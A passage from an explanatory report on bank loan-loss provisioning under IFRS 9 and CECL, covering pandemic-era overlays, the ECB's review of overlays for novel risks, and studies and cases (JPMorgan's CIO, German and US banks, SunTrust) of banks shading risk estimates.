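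A third method is to add a lump sum, say £50m, to the bank's total provision. This is quick, and it can cover a risk that managers can't yet locate. But the £50m isn't tied to particular loans, so it moves no loans into stage 2, and nobody can later compare it with the loans that defaulted. The ESRB's *Request for Information*, a submission to the IASB from the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, cites a supervisory finding that such overlays tend to go with lower provisions relative to loans.

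### Provisions in 2020

In the first half of 2020, large euro-area banks made new provisions at an annual rate of 0.76% of their loans, more than 2.5 times the rate a year earlier (Rancoita and Móré, *Causes and implications of variation in euro area banks' recent loan loss provisioning*, 2020). The rate was still below the peaks of 1.2% to 1.4% in the downturns of 2008–09 and 2011–13. Mazars' *Covid-19* (2021), a survey of European banks' annual reports, found that the average charge for the whole of 2020 was 3.5 times that of 2019. Overlays made up an average of 27% of the 2020 charge.

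American banks reacted much more strongly. Provisions at a group of large banks rose by 65% in the first quarter, though Wall (2020) attributed about half of the rise to the switch to CECL and the rest to higher expected losses. The EBA compared the two regions by their cost of risk, the annualised charge for bad loans as a share of lending, which excludes the one-off effect of the switch. It also simulated what EU banks would have charged if they had counted lifetime losses on every loan.

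| Cost of risk | US banks | EU banks | EU banks, lifetime losses on all loans (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 0.54% | 0.45% | 0.67% |
| March 2020 | 1.96% | 0.77% | 1.55% |
| June 2020 | 2.16% | 0.82% | 1.52% |
| September 2020 | 1.62% | 0.70% | |
| December 2020 | 1.27% | 0.70% | |

The simulation closes about half of the June gap between the two regions, but the EBA had to assume that loans had an average remaining life of 5.8 years and that losses rise in proportion to it. In an extreme version, where stage 1 loans are provisioned at the same rate as stage 2 loans, the EU figure for June is 2.81%, higher than the American one. Because the result ranges from half of the gap to more than all of it depending on the assumptions, the simulation doesn't establish how much the accounting rules mattered.

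Differences in lending and unemployment are also plausible causes. Consumer credit made up 16% of American banks' loans and about 6% of European banks', and unemployment strongly affects losses on it. American unemployment soared between February and April, while the EU's rose only from 6.5% to 6.6%, partly because governments paid employers to keep staff. But GDP fell further in the EU, which should have raised European provisions. The guidance on payment holidays probably held down European provisions too, because keeping a loan in stage 1 saves a bank a large charge under IFRS 9 but doesn't change its provision under CECL. Even so, EU banks' stage 2 loans grew by €273 billion, or 29%, in the first half of the year.

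### A comparison within the United States

In *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*, Federal Reserve economists Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues (2021) avoided some of these problems by comparing two groups of American banks. The first group adopted CECL on 1 January 2020 and held 78% of US bank loans. The second was still using the old incurred-loss method in June 2021. Both faced the same national economy and federal support. The figures below show each group's total provisions, with the end of 2019 set to 100.

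| | CECL banks | Banks on the old method |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 January 2020, after the switch | 137.4 | 100 |
| June 2020 | 213.3 | 132.3 |
| June 2021 | 164.0 | 131.5 |

Loudis and colleagues put the increase in CECL banks' provisions in the first half of 2020 at 76% of their end-2019 level. As a share of the higher level after the switch to CECL, which is a fairer base, the increase was 55%, still well above the other group's 32%. CECL banks then released about two-thirds of that increase within a year as the outlook improved, while provisions at the other banks barely moved. CECL banks tend to be larger than the others, but their provisions also rose faster in five of the six loan categories, so a different mix of loans is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

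The study also tested whether CECL had made banks lend less. For each type of loan, it compared the change in growth at CECL banks with the change at other banks, excluding the very largest and smallest. Only a mixed category of consumer loans grew significantly more slowly at CECL banks, where its growth had already followed a different trend before 2020. Lending may have held up because the capital relief roughly cancelled CECL's effect on the banks' total capital.

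The ABA Banking Journal (2022), published by the American banks' trade association, objected that the pandemic was an awful time to judge the standard. It cited large banks' modelling, which suggested that CECL would have made provisions more procyclical in 2006–2010. Banks have a stake in CECL and had lobbied on it, but Loudis and colleagues share part of the concern, because credit risk usually builds up before a recession and in 2020 it did not. Their study shows that CECL provisions respond quickly once forecasts change, but it can't show whether banks would anticipate an ordinary credit crisis.

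European data are less favorable to expected-loss accounting. Behn and Couaillier of the ECB used up to 30 million observations of business loans from 2018 to 2022, some under IFRS 9 and some under older national rules. They compared how much different banks set aside for loans to the same firm in the same quarter. Provisions under IFRS 9 were higher by about 0.5% of the loan and rose more during the pandemic, but banks still made most provisions when the borrower defaulted. Average provisions were 1.5% of a loan in stage 1, 6% in stage 2 and 24.5% in stage 3, and many loans reached stage 2 late or never.

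### The releases of 2021

European banks' loan-loss charges fell by 86% between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2021, according to Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021). Nine of the 26 banks released more provisions than they set aside, which added to their profit. Changes in overlays made up 54% of the effect on profit, twice their share in 2020. The average charge for all of 2021 was 81% lower than in 2020, according to Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2022).

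The expected wave of defaults had not come. The share of EU banks' loans that were non-performing, meaning that borrowers had stopped paying or seemed unlikely to pay in full, kept falling in 2020, and the American share rose only slightly. Payment holidays lowered both figures, since postponed payments did not count as late, and sales of bad loans also lowered the European one. But euro-area banks' stock of bad loans kept shrinking in Behn and Couaillier's data, which run to the end of 2022.

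A bank may have to release part of a provision even if its original estimate was sound. If the invented bank sets aside £106m and its base case then happens, it will release the £46m it held for worse economies, even if all its weights were right. Low losses also don't prove that supervisors were right to encourage banks to expect a quick rebound, because governments kept extending their support and nobody in April 2020 knew that they would. The pandemic produced only one outcome for the whole banking system, which is too little evidence to judge whether a set of probabilities was good or just lucky.

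### Whether overlays rescued the estimates

Banks needed to adjust their models' output because the models ignored either the lockdowns or the state's response to them. The ESRB accepts that overlays could be justified in 2020, because no bank had a reliable history of comparable events from which to estimate defaults.

It is harder to show that the overlays were the right size. The EBA found that the banks whose estimated default probabilities rose least in the pandemic used overlays, as they should if judgement was to make up for unresponsive models. But in many cases those overlays changed the provision by less than 10%, and the EBA doubted that this was enough. Few banks followed Enria's suggestion to move part of a portfolio to lifetime losses. The ESRB notes that when banks used overlays to assign loans to stages, they mostly did so to keep loans in stage 1.

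Overlays therefore let banks publish a defensible figure when their models could not produce one, but that does not show that managers' judgement made the figure more accurate. Testing this would require comparing each bank's provision, with and without its overlay, against its later losses. Because state support prevented most losses, even that comparison would be weak evidence of how well managers had judged the underlying risk.

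### Comparing one bank with another

The case that provisions became hard to compare is stronger. The *Report on the application of the IFRS 7 and IFRS 9 requirements* (2021), by the EU securities regulator ESMA, reviewed the 2020 accounts of 44 European banks. It found that the banks did not always give enough detail about their overlays. Many use a relative rise in default probability to decide when a loan enters stage 2, but only half of those disclosed how large the rise must be. Of the banks that said they changed their stage 2 indicators because of the pandemic, a third explained the changes in detail. The weights on the most optimistic and pessimistic scenarios ranged from 1% to 40%. Deloitte's *Are Your CECL Disclosures in Good Standing* found that American first-quarter filings varied too.

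Behn and Couaillier compared banks that lent to the same firm, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the differences in provisions. During the pandemic, a bank with 5.8 percentage points more capital above its requirements than another bank raised its IFRS 9 provisions by 0.3 percentage points more. The difference was smaller under the older national rules, which allow less use of forecasts. An investor comparing two banks' provisions therefore saw the effects of both their borrowers' risk and the capital each bank had to absorb losses.

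Besides using overlays, banks can exercise that discretion when they choose their scenarios, weights and stage 2 triggers, and the study does not separate these choices. A monitoring report by the EBA (2021) concluded that no single practice strongly drove the level of provisions. Banning overlays would thus have left much of the variation in place, and might have pushed managers to alter inputs instead, which is harder for outsiders to see.

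ESMA's remedy was for banks to disclose more about their overlays and scenarios. For each material overlay, it expects a bank to publish the effect on the provision, the reason and the method, and to explain any significant change since the previous year. It also recommends that banks show what their provision would be if each scenario in turn had a 100% weight, as Lloyds does. Such disclosure was still needed after the pandemic, since the EBA later found that overlays were becoming an integral part of how banks estimate their losses.

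## The European Central Bank's review of overlays

Banks kept using overlays after the pandemic, and by 2022 they had new reasons to. Russia had invaded Ukraine, energy supplies were uncertain, inflation and interest rates were rising, and supervisors were asking about losses from climate change. Banks had few records of how such events affect borrowers, so their models could not estimate the losses. In November 2022 the ECB began reviewing how banks were allowing for these "novel risks".

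The ECB sent detailed questionnaires to 51 banks, almost half of those it supervises directly. The questionnaires covered energy supply, supply chains, the environment, inflation and geopolitics, and asked each bank to describe its ten most significant adjustments. *Overlays and in-model adjustments* (McCaul and Walter, 2023), by two senior ECB supervisors, reported the first results. Overlays made up 28% of provisions on performing loans (those in stages 1 and 2). The share at individual banks ranged from zero to well above 70%.

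The ECB told each bank what it had found and how to improve, then repeated the exercise a year later. It added high interest rates to the list of risks, with particular attention to commercial property. *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (July 2024) compares the original banks' answers in the two rounds. The second-round answers on climate and geopolitics were as follows.

| How banks allowed for the risk | Climate and environment | Geopolitics |
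|---|---|---|
| Overlay, or an adjustment inside the model | 55% | 67% |
| General economic forecasts only | 12% | 19% |
| No allowance | 33% | 14% |

Only 2% of banks made no allowance for the most widely covered risk. The largest change was in climate and environmental risk, where the share of banks using an overlay or a model adjustment rose from 16% to 55% in a year. Banks evidently respond to letters from their supervisor. But a bank that added a token amount counts toward the 55% just as much as one that re-rated all its clients. Mazars reviewed the 2025 accounts of 26 large European banks and found that climate overlays generally remained small.

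### Why a GDP forecast misses the loss

Where data are scarce, the ECB considers a well-designed overlay the best method available, better than a statistical model fitted to too little data and much better than ignoring the risk. A model needs past cases to estimate, for example, how much a carbon tax raises defaults. With hardly any cases, the estimate is mostly noise, and including it can also make the model worse at predicting ordinary defaults.

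Some banks replied that their existing models already covered the new risks, because a war or a drought would show up in the GDP forecast. Between 12% and 21% of banks relied on this argument, depending on the risk, and their number had grown since the first round. The ECB rejects it because banks designed those models before 2018, and the models can't distinguish between borrowers that a new risk affects very differently. The ECB's example is a trade war that leaves GDP unchanged but bankrupts firms that depend on exports.

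Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to exporters and €1 billion to firms that sell at home. Each borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank loses 40% of the balance when one defaults, so its twelve-month provision is €16m. A trade war then cuts the exporters' sales and raises the other firms' sales by the same amount. The exporters' chance of default rises to 10%, while the other firms' falls to 1%.

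| | Exporters | Other firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade war | €8m | €8m | €16m |
| After it | €40m | €4m | €44m |
| Model that uses only GDP | €8m | €8m | €16m |

Total sales have not changed, so the model still gives €16m. But the harm to firms that lose sales outweighs the benefit to firms that gain them. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied across borrowers in one economy instead of across economies.

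If the bank lowered its GDP forecast until the provision reached €44m, the model would assign every borrower a 5.5% chance of default, which is far too low for the exporters and far too high for everyone else. McCaul and Walter warn that banks which miss novel risks may also misprice new loans, charging too little for risky ones and losing safer customers to competitors.

Many banks still lack the tools to do better. Around half of the banks in the 2025 euro-area stress test had no internal models for specific sectors and relied on basic sensitivities, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), the summary of its annual review of each bank.

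### Why a lump sum is too crude

In the first round, 31 banks used only overlays that added an amount to the total provision, without changing the probability of default or the share lost in a default. The ECB wants banks to stop doing this, partly because expected loss is the product of those two quantities. Suppose higher interest rates raise a property developer's chance of default from 2% to 4%, and falling property prices raise the share the bank would lose from 40% to 60%. The expected loss before these changes was 0.8% of the loan. A bank that estimates the two effects separately and adds them would raise it by 0.8 percentage points for the higher chance of default and 0.4 points for the larger share lost, to 2.0%. Multiplying the new figures gives 2.4%.

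A lump sum also moves no loans to stage 2, which is the more expensive omission. Suppose the exporters in the trade war have a 25% chance of defaulting before their loans end. A lump sum of €32m would bring the provision on their loans up to the correct twelve-month figure of €40m, but if the bank moved the loans to stage 2, it would need a provision of €100m.

The ECB calls it a clear contradiction for a bank to treat a risk as large enough to raise the provision but ignore it when assigning loans to stages. It found banks' most severe deficiencies in stage assignment, including some breaches of the accounting standard. A bank that cannot tell which exporters will fail can still move a portion of the whole group to stage 2, as Enria had suggested in April 2020. By the second round, only 38% of banks allowed for such collective moves, up from 29%. Just under half said their adjustments affected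 stages at all.

Banks with cruder methods also set aside less. In the first round, the banks that used only lump sums had significantly lower provisions relative to their performing loans than the eight that adjusted default probabilities. In the second, banks that did not connect their overlays to stages had lower provisions and fewer stage 2 loans. These are correlations, and the ECB's published comparisons do not rule out that banks with safer borrowers put less effort into their overlays. Part of the stage 2 gap also follows almost by definition, because a bank whose overlays never move loans into stage 2 will have fewer loans there.

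The ECB attributes the pattern to the shape of credit losses. It argues that because a few outcomes are very bad, a bank that gathers more information will set aside more, which gives banks a natural incentive not to improve their methods. This isn't true in general, because new information raises an unbiased estimate in some cases and lowers it in others, with no change on average. The argument works only for banks whose estimates had left out some of the bad outcomes. That may well describe a bank that has ignored a trade war, but a supervisor who expects every improvement to raise provisions could push banks above the unbiased figure that IFRS 9 requires.

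### Tests for a sound overlay

The ECB expects a bank to start with a specific risk, work out which sectors it affects, and identify the most exposed groups of borrowers. The bank should then estimate how much the risk changes those borrowers' probability of default and the share of their loans the bank would lose in a default, and use the result when assigning the loans to stages.

McCaul and Walter describe several ways to do this without a history of losses. Some banks recalculated borrowers' financial figures under a scenario, such as a higher carbon price, and re-rated each client on the results. Others used households' payment records to simulate how a higher cost of living would affect their ability to repay. A bank can also study a representative sample of clients in depth and extrapolate to the rest. The likelihood of the scenario remains a matter of judgement in all of these methods,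 but they let a reviewer dispute a particular step, such as the assumed carbon price.

By contrast, an "umbrella overlay" covers several unrelated risks or very different groups of borrowers with one amount. The ECB also criticised banks that cited expert judgement with nothing to support it or declared a risk immaterial without analysing it. In the second round, a third of banks still relied too heavily on purely subjective judgement.

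Governance was also weak at many banks, and the ECB rated it satisfactory at only 30. About two-thirds of the banks reviewed had a process for identifying new risks often enough and deciding whether each needed an overlay. But 44% did not describe a clear division of tasks, including who should escalate a problem, and reported little or no involvement by their finance and business departments. This left the decision mostly to risk departments, with few checks. The ECB thinks risk specialists may concentrate on what they can model, whereas accountants have centuries of experience with risks that cannot be modelled.

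Such checks matter because overlays seem to rise with profits. The ECB plotted the 51 banks' provisions against their profits before provisions, using figures for the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits had larger overlays, and this relationship was statistically significant, but provisions from the models showed no such relationship. Riskier lending probably doesn't explain the difference. Banks charge riskier borrowers more interest, which could raise profits and provisions together, but the models' provisions should then have risen too. The ECB concludes that banks used overlays to manage their reported earnings, setting aside more when they could afford it. The evidence comes from one date and a modest number of banks, so it shows a tendency but not which overlays were too large or too small.

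The ECB's published tests do not require banks to compare an overlay with later losses or to set a condition for removing it. The comparison is hard when the feared event does not happen, because without a trade war, low defaults among exporters are little evidence of whether a 10% estimate was sensible. If a trade war does happen, the bank can check whether exporters defaulted more often than other firms and by how much. Setting a removal condition is easier, since a bank could commit to dropping an overlay once its model includes the risk, or once a certain number of quarters pass without the event. Without such a commitment, managers can release the money in whichever year they need the profit.

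Mazars found that overlays fell from an average of 16% of loan-loss allowances in 2021 to 9% in 2025, as banks updated their models and the sources of uncertainty changed. The ECB saw no downward trend up to the end of 2023, when overlays still made up roughly a quarter of provisions on performing loans. The two measures differ because the Mazars figure includes provisions on loans that have already gone bad and covers several banks outside the euro area.

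### What the ECB can require

The ECB has a say in banks' provisions because they affect capital, although it does not set accounting rules and is not an accounting supervisor. It may challenge a bank's provisioning when it has a particular concern that the bank has not covered its risks.

The ECB usually starts with written findings and recommendations. If a bank does not act on them, the ECB can require a specific provisioning policy under Article 16 of the 2013 regulation that gave it its supervisory tasks. The ECB reported that by November 2025 the large majority of banks had complied with the measures from the overlay review. A minority still had severe deficiencies, and the ECB had begun imposing specific provisioning requirements on them. It did not name these banks or say how many there were, so an investor reading a bank's accounts cannot tell whether the ECB distrusts the bank's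 provisions.

The ECB can also leave a bank's provisions unchanged and require more capital. In its 2025 review it did this with nine banks whose provisions on non-performing loans fell short, adding between 0.03% and 0.18% of risk-weighted assets to their capital requirements. This helps a supervisor who doubts an estimate, because it protects depositors without a dispute over how to account for the loans.

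The ECB can back these powers with financial penalties. According to its annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026), it issued 31 binding decisions on climate-risk management in 2023 and 2024, with penalties that would build up daily if a bank missed its deadline. The vast majority of banks met the requirements early. In 2025, the ECB concluded one case by setting the total that a bank had to pay. These decisions concerned climate-risk management in general, not overlays, but the ECB can use the same procedure to enforce other binding requirements.

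Overlays have since become less prominent in the ECB's work. Its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) lists "arbitrary overlays" among the problems that persist at some banks, but leaves the follow-up to routine supervision and directs the ECB's main credit-risk effort to lending standards. The *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), issued in November 2026, focus on banks' financial and operational resilience, according to the ECB (2026) announcement.

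### Other authorities

The EBA and the Bank of England both raised explicit concerns about overlays within a few weeks in late 2023, according to *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The EBA raised its concerns in its second monitoring report on IFRS 9. That report concentrated on high-default portfolios, according to Management Solutions' *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU institutions*. Defaults are relatively common in these types of lending, so banks have more data for their models, and a general shortage of defaults is a weaker justification for an overlay.

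The Bank of England's PRA bases its letters to finance chiefs, such as the one of September 2025, on auditors' reports, which draw on the auditors' detailed knowledge of each bank. The ECB instead uses a common questionnaire, which makes it easier to count how many banks share a weakness.

IFRS 9 does not define an overlay, and neither authority can change the standard. The IASB can, and it opened a review of the standard's loan-loss rules in May 2023. It asked whether the rules had fatal flaws and how detailed and consistent banks' information about overlays was. Mazars reports that the IASB concluded the rules were meeting their objectives, although some areas, including overlays, could benefit from clarification or improvement. This verdict is milder than the ECB's but compatible with it, because the ECB mostly accuses banks of failing to follow the standard, and rewriting the standard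 might not solve that problem.

### Whether review makes estimates too similar

A supervisor who compares banks and urges the outliers to copy their peers may make estimates more alike without making them more accurate. IFRS 9 sets principles and leaves the method to each bank, partly because banks know their own borrowers. If every bank adopts the same scenarios and sector ratings, they will also share any mistakes in them, and investors will have no dissenting estimate to warn them. A bank with good reasons for an unusual figure may also decide it isn't worth defending. The pressure could spread beyond the banks in the review, because the ECB's expectations are likely to become the market standard, according to *Novel Challenges from "Novel Risks"* by the consultancy d-fine.

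The ECB responds that it is trying to improve methods and does not set a target for the amount. It accepts that banks' overlays may differ because their borrowers and models do, but it attributes part of the variation to unsupported methods and subjective guesses. It also argues that its expectations cannot be unreasonable, since many banks already meet them. This is a fair defence of asking banks to connect overlays to stages, because a bank can make its own accounts consistent without agreeing with any other bank. The defence is weaker when the ECB treats low provisions as a sign of bad practice, since a bank can then satisfy its supervisor by moving closer to the average.

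Banks' provisions have become more alike. Among the banks Mazars studied, provisions ranged from 0.3% to 4.2% of loans in 2020 and from 0.3% to 2.5% in 2025. Only the top of the range changed, whereas pressure from a supervisor trying to raise low estimates would be expected to lift the bottom. The end of the pandemic and sales of bad loans are therefore likelier main causes. Banks' judgements still differ widely. Overlays in 2025 ranged from a 3% reduction in a bank's allowance to 39% of the total, and while most banks used three or four economic scenarios, one used 50 and gave each a weight of 2%.

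Banks' central forecasts are closer together. Mazars compared nine banks' base cases for euro-area growth in 2026 and found a range of 0.8% to 1.5%, around an ECB projection of 1.2%. Forecasters who see the same data will often agree, and in 2020 the ECB had told banks to start from its own projections. If those projections are wrong, many banks' provisions will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing banks will not reveal the error.

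## How banks have shaded risk estimates

In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office (CIO) of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, went over its risk limit and got back under it by changing the model that measured the risk. The CIO invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It had also built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default.

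The limit applied to value-at-risk, here the loss that the portfolio should not exceed on 95% of trading days. Because it is a percentile of the distribution of daily gains and losses, it does not measure how bad the other 5% of days could be.

### JPMorgan's new model

A US Senate subcommittee investigated the trades and published its findings in March 2013. The CIO had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and the bank as a whole had one of $125 million. On 16 January the CIO exceeded its limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit. Managers asked for higher limits that would last until the end of the month. They told the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that a new model awaiting approval would cut the CIO's value-at-risk by 44%, and he agreed to the increase.

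The new model came into use at the end of January, and the CIO's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which gave the unit room to add to its positions. Over the first three months of the year, the face value of its credit derivatives tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The old figure did not predict a loss of that size either, since $132 million was an estimate for one bad day and the losses built up over months. But under the old model, either the CIO would have had to shrink its positions in January or senior managers would have had to keep raising the limit and explain why.

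JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff ran the new model on a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so the spreadsheet recorded a rise from 100 to 110 as 4.8% rather than 9.5%. Smaller recorded moves make a portfolio look less volatile, which lowers its value-at-risk. The inquiry could not establish how much of the fall in value-at-risk came from this mistake and how much from the intended change of method.

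It is not clear that anyone set out to deceive. CIO staff had been working on the new model since 2011 and may have sincerely thought the old one too conservative. But they pressed the bank's model reviewers for a quick decision while the unit was over its limit, and the reviewers approved the model before anyone had automated the spreadsheets. The formula mistake helped bring the unit back under its limit, and nobody caught it until after the losses. If it had doubled value-at-risk instead, people would probably have checked the formulas the same day. A firm can end up with a biased estimate even if all its employees are honest, because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

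A change of model leaves a clear trace, because the reported figure jumps on a known date without a matching change in the portfolio. A reviewer can ask for both models' figures on the same positions, which JPMorgan was able to produce. In April it reported that the CIO's average value-at-risk for the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning the new model. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received notice of the January breaches and the coming model change but did not challenge them at the time.

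Reviewers can also compare value-at-risk with the trading results that follow. If daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed a correct 95% figure on about one day in 20, and a figure half that size on about one day in five. Over two months, that is roughly nine days instead of two. This check works because a trading desk produces a new result every day.

Early in 2012, JPMorgan used another of its own measures to estimate that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, very close to the eventual loss. The CIO's risk staff dismissed the number as "garbage".

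### German banks and their own models

Economists have looked for behaviour like JPMorgan's across thousands of business loans. Under the Basel rules, a bank can use its own estimates of default probability to calculate how much capital it must hold, once a supervisor has approved its model. Lower estimates reduce that requirement, so the bank gains by reporting them.

Germany phased in this system, which made it possible to test. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, and only once they felt comfortable that each model was reliable. For several years, a bank could therefore have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. Reported default probabilities were significantly lower in the approved portfolios, while actual defaults and losses were higher.

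Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, estimate that banks' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. If 2% of the borrowers in a portfolio defaulted, for example, the bank would have predicted between 1% and 1.5%.

Honest error, such as fitting a model to calm years before a crisis, is a poor explanation for the gap between predicted and actual defaults, because loans outside the approved portfolios went through the same years without the same gap. Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models. The people pricing those loans seem to have known about risks that the reported estimates left out.

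The German result is unusually strong evidence of bias because it compares estimates with actual defaults. It also shows the limits of approving a model in advance, since the estimates were too low even though supervisors had examined the models and approved them only once satisfied.

### Fifteen banks and the same loans

Several banks often share one large loan, and each separately estimates how likely the borrower is to default. American supervisors collect these estimates. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used them to compare 15 very large banks from 2010 to 2013, with data on 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers.

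For each loan and quarter, the study compared each bank's estimated default probability with the median across banks. If the banks differed only by chance, each bank's differences from the median would roughly cancel across loans, but one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Small differences like this affect how much capital a bank must hold. Plosser and Santos calculate that cutting a default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk-weighted value of a typical loan from 90% of its size to 75%, which reduces the capital required against it by a sixth.

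These figures alone don't prove that banks shaded their estimates. A bank whose managers are comfortable with risk might choose to hold little capital and also sincerely expect fewer defaults. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time. When a bank's capital ratio fell, its estimates tended to fall relative to those of other banks, which a stable attitude to risk would not explain.

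A bank might also join only the loans it honestly considers safer than its rivals do. If so, the link should be weaker among banks that arrange loans for others, because an arranger has fees and a client relationship at stake and can't easily stay out. But the link was stronger among arrangers reporting on new loans.

Incompetence is a poor explanation for the gap too, because it would produce errors in both directions. The gap was also widest on large loans and risky borrowers, where a low estimate saved the most capital, and it was wider for private companies, about which outsiders know little.

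The most telling test compared banks' reported default probabilities with the interest rates they charged. A bank that believes its own estimates should charge more to borrowers it thinks are more likely to default. The reported probabilities explained less of the variation in interest rates at banks with little capital than at well-capitalised banks. The banks with little capital were apparently setting rates using information they had left out of their reported estimates. Without waiting for any loan to default, a reviewer can use this kind of test to check whether a firm acts on the number it reports.

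Even so, Plosser and Santos measured bias by comparing banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults. If all 15 banks were too optimistic, the median estimate would be too low and the method would not detect it. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main conclusion that banks with less capital report lower risk estimates.

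Much of the disagreement between banks is probably honest. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks gave very different default probabilities to the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace the differences to banks' models, incentives and private information. Borrowers pay significantly higher interest when banks disagree more about them, even after allowing for measured risk. Lenders evidently treat the spread of estimates as information about the loan.

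Plosser and Santos warn that a bank may report what it expects other banks to report if it knows its supervisor will formally compare them. They suggest penalties instead, noting that banks faced no specified penalty when their models performed badly.

### Provisions at banks short of capital

Banks use estimates of default probability to set provisions as well as capital, and IFRS 9 gives them further choices beyond the model. Behn and Couaillier, who compared banks lending to the same firm to study the pandemic, also examined ordinary times. Their data cover 1,721 euro-area banks from late 2018 to the end of 2022.

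A bank's capital headroom is the capital it holds above what supervisors require. When two banks lent to the same firm in the same quarter, a bank with 5.8 percentage points more headroom set aside an extra 0.48% of the loan, about a ninth of the average provision of 4.3%. Behn and Couaillier describe this pattern as "provisioning as much as you can afford".

Only a comparison of banks lending to the same borrower could show this. In 2018 the banks with less headroom had higher total provisions, because they still had more bad loans from earlier crises. An investor reading their accounts might have concluded that they were more cautious than other banks.

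The gap was about the same size under IFRS 9 and under the older national rules, so banks had discretion before 2018 too. But under IFRS 9, banks with more headroom raised their provisions faster in the months before a borrower defaulted, whereas under the national rules the difference appeared only after the default, when there was much less to forecast.

Much of a bank's discretion is in deciding when to move a loan to stage 2. Of the IFRS 9 loans that later defaulted, about half were still in stage 1 two quarters before default, and about 35% were still there one quarter before. Moving a loan to stage 2 raised the average provision from 1.0% of the loan to 3.8%. On a €10 million loan, a bank that waits therefore keeps an extra €280,000 in its capital until it moves the loan. Banks with less headroom were less likely to move a loan, and when they did, they raised the provision by less.

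Behn and Couaillier write that banks are "either unwilling or unable" to spot trouble early enough. Every bank sometimes misses a borrower's decline, but it is harder to explain innocently why banks with little spare capital do so more often than other banks lending to the same firms. Cautious managers, though, may both hold more capital and expect larger losses, and the study's controls for size, profitability and funding don't measure caution. The study also doesn't establish which banks had the right figure, so those with plenty of capital may have set aside too much.

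*Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, by Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), compares the internal ratings that German banks gave to the same borrowers around the investment-grade threshold. IFRS 9 allows a bank to leave a loan in stage 1 if its credit risk is low, and an investment-grade rating is the usual test. Banks that had to adopt IFRS 9 gave these borrowers better ratings than banks that did not. Moving a borrower just above the threshold saves a bank far more than the same improvement elsewhere on the scale, so a reviewer should look for an unusual number of borrowers who only just pass.

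A bank short of capital can sometimes help society by avoiding a sudden rise in provisions, because it can then keep lending in a downturn. Behn and Couaillier acknowledge this benefit but weigh it against the risk that the bank will have too little set aside when the losses arrive. Investors can't see that the bank has made this trade-off.

### Changing the weights

These studies measure a default probability, a rating or a final provision, and none isolates the effect of scenario weights. The evidence that banks use weights to shade provisions is therefore mostly indirect. For example, the EBA found that some banks changed scenarios or weights to reduce the effect of the worst case. Banks have a clear temptation to do this, because the invented bank could cut its provision by £17m if it halved the 10% weight on its severe scenario.

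Even 20 years without a severe recession would only modestly favour a weight of 5% a year over one of 10%. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of such a run is 36% at the lower weight and 12% at the higher. After 20 years, the managers who chose the lower weight would probably have retired.

Evidence of shading has to come from the bank's own records. A table like Lloyds's lets anyone reverse a change in the scenario weights and see how much it altered the loss provision. A reviewer can also compare several years of weights with the bank's profits before provisions. Weights that turn optimistic whenever profits are poor would be suspicious, even if each year's choice looked reasonable. Lloyds holds its weights fixed, so this test is unnecessary for the weights themselves.

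Fixed weights don't remove the discretion. The invented bank could leave the severe scenario at 10% but make its recession milder, so that the loss falls from £400m to £230m. This would also lower the provision by £17m, and the scenario would still look severe enough because £230m is nearly twice the loss in the ordinary downside. To detect the change, a reader needs to compare the unemployment and house prices assumed in each scenario with last year's assumptions.

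An honest forecaster will change both the scenarios and their weights when the economy changes. A bank that puts more weight on its severe scenario before a recession and less afterwards is doing what IFRS 9 requires. A reviewer can therefore ask what new information arrived between two estimates, and whether other forecasters responded to it in the same direction. If a bank became more optimistic while most other forecasters became less so, it may still be right, but it should be able to explain why.

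### Adjustments that overstate the risk

The estimates discussed so far were too low, but in 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, objected to one that it considered too high. The SEC examined the accounts of SunTrust, an Atlanta bank, as part of SunTrust's purchase of another bank, Crestar. SunTrust agreed to restate its results for 1994 to 1996, reducing its provisions by a total of $100 million and so raising its past profits. The SEC did not charge SunTrust with fraud.

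A bank may want excessive provisions because it can release them later. Suppose a bank expects to lose £60m a year on its loans and has a good year and then a bad one. In the good year it adds a £60m overlay that it does not need, and in the bad year it releases it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before provisions | £180m | £240m | £120m |
| Provision for expected losses | £60m | £60m | £60m |
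| Profit without the overlay | £120m | £180m | £60m |
| Change in overlay | none | +£60m | −£60m |
| Profit the bank reports | £120m | £120m | £120m |

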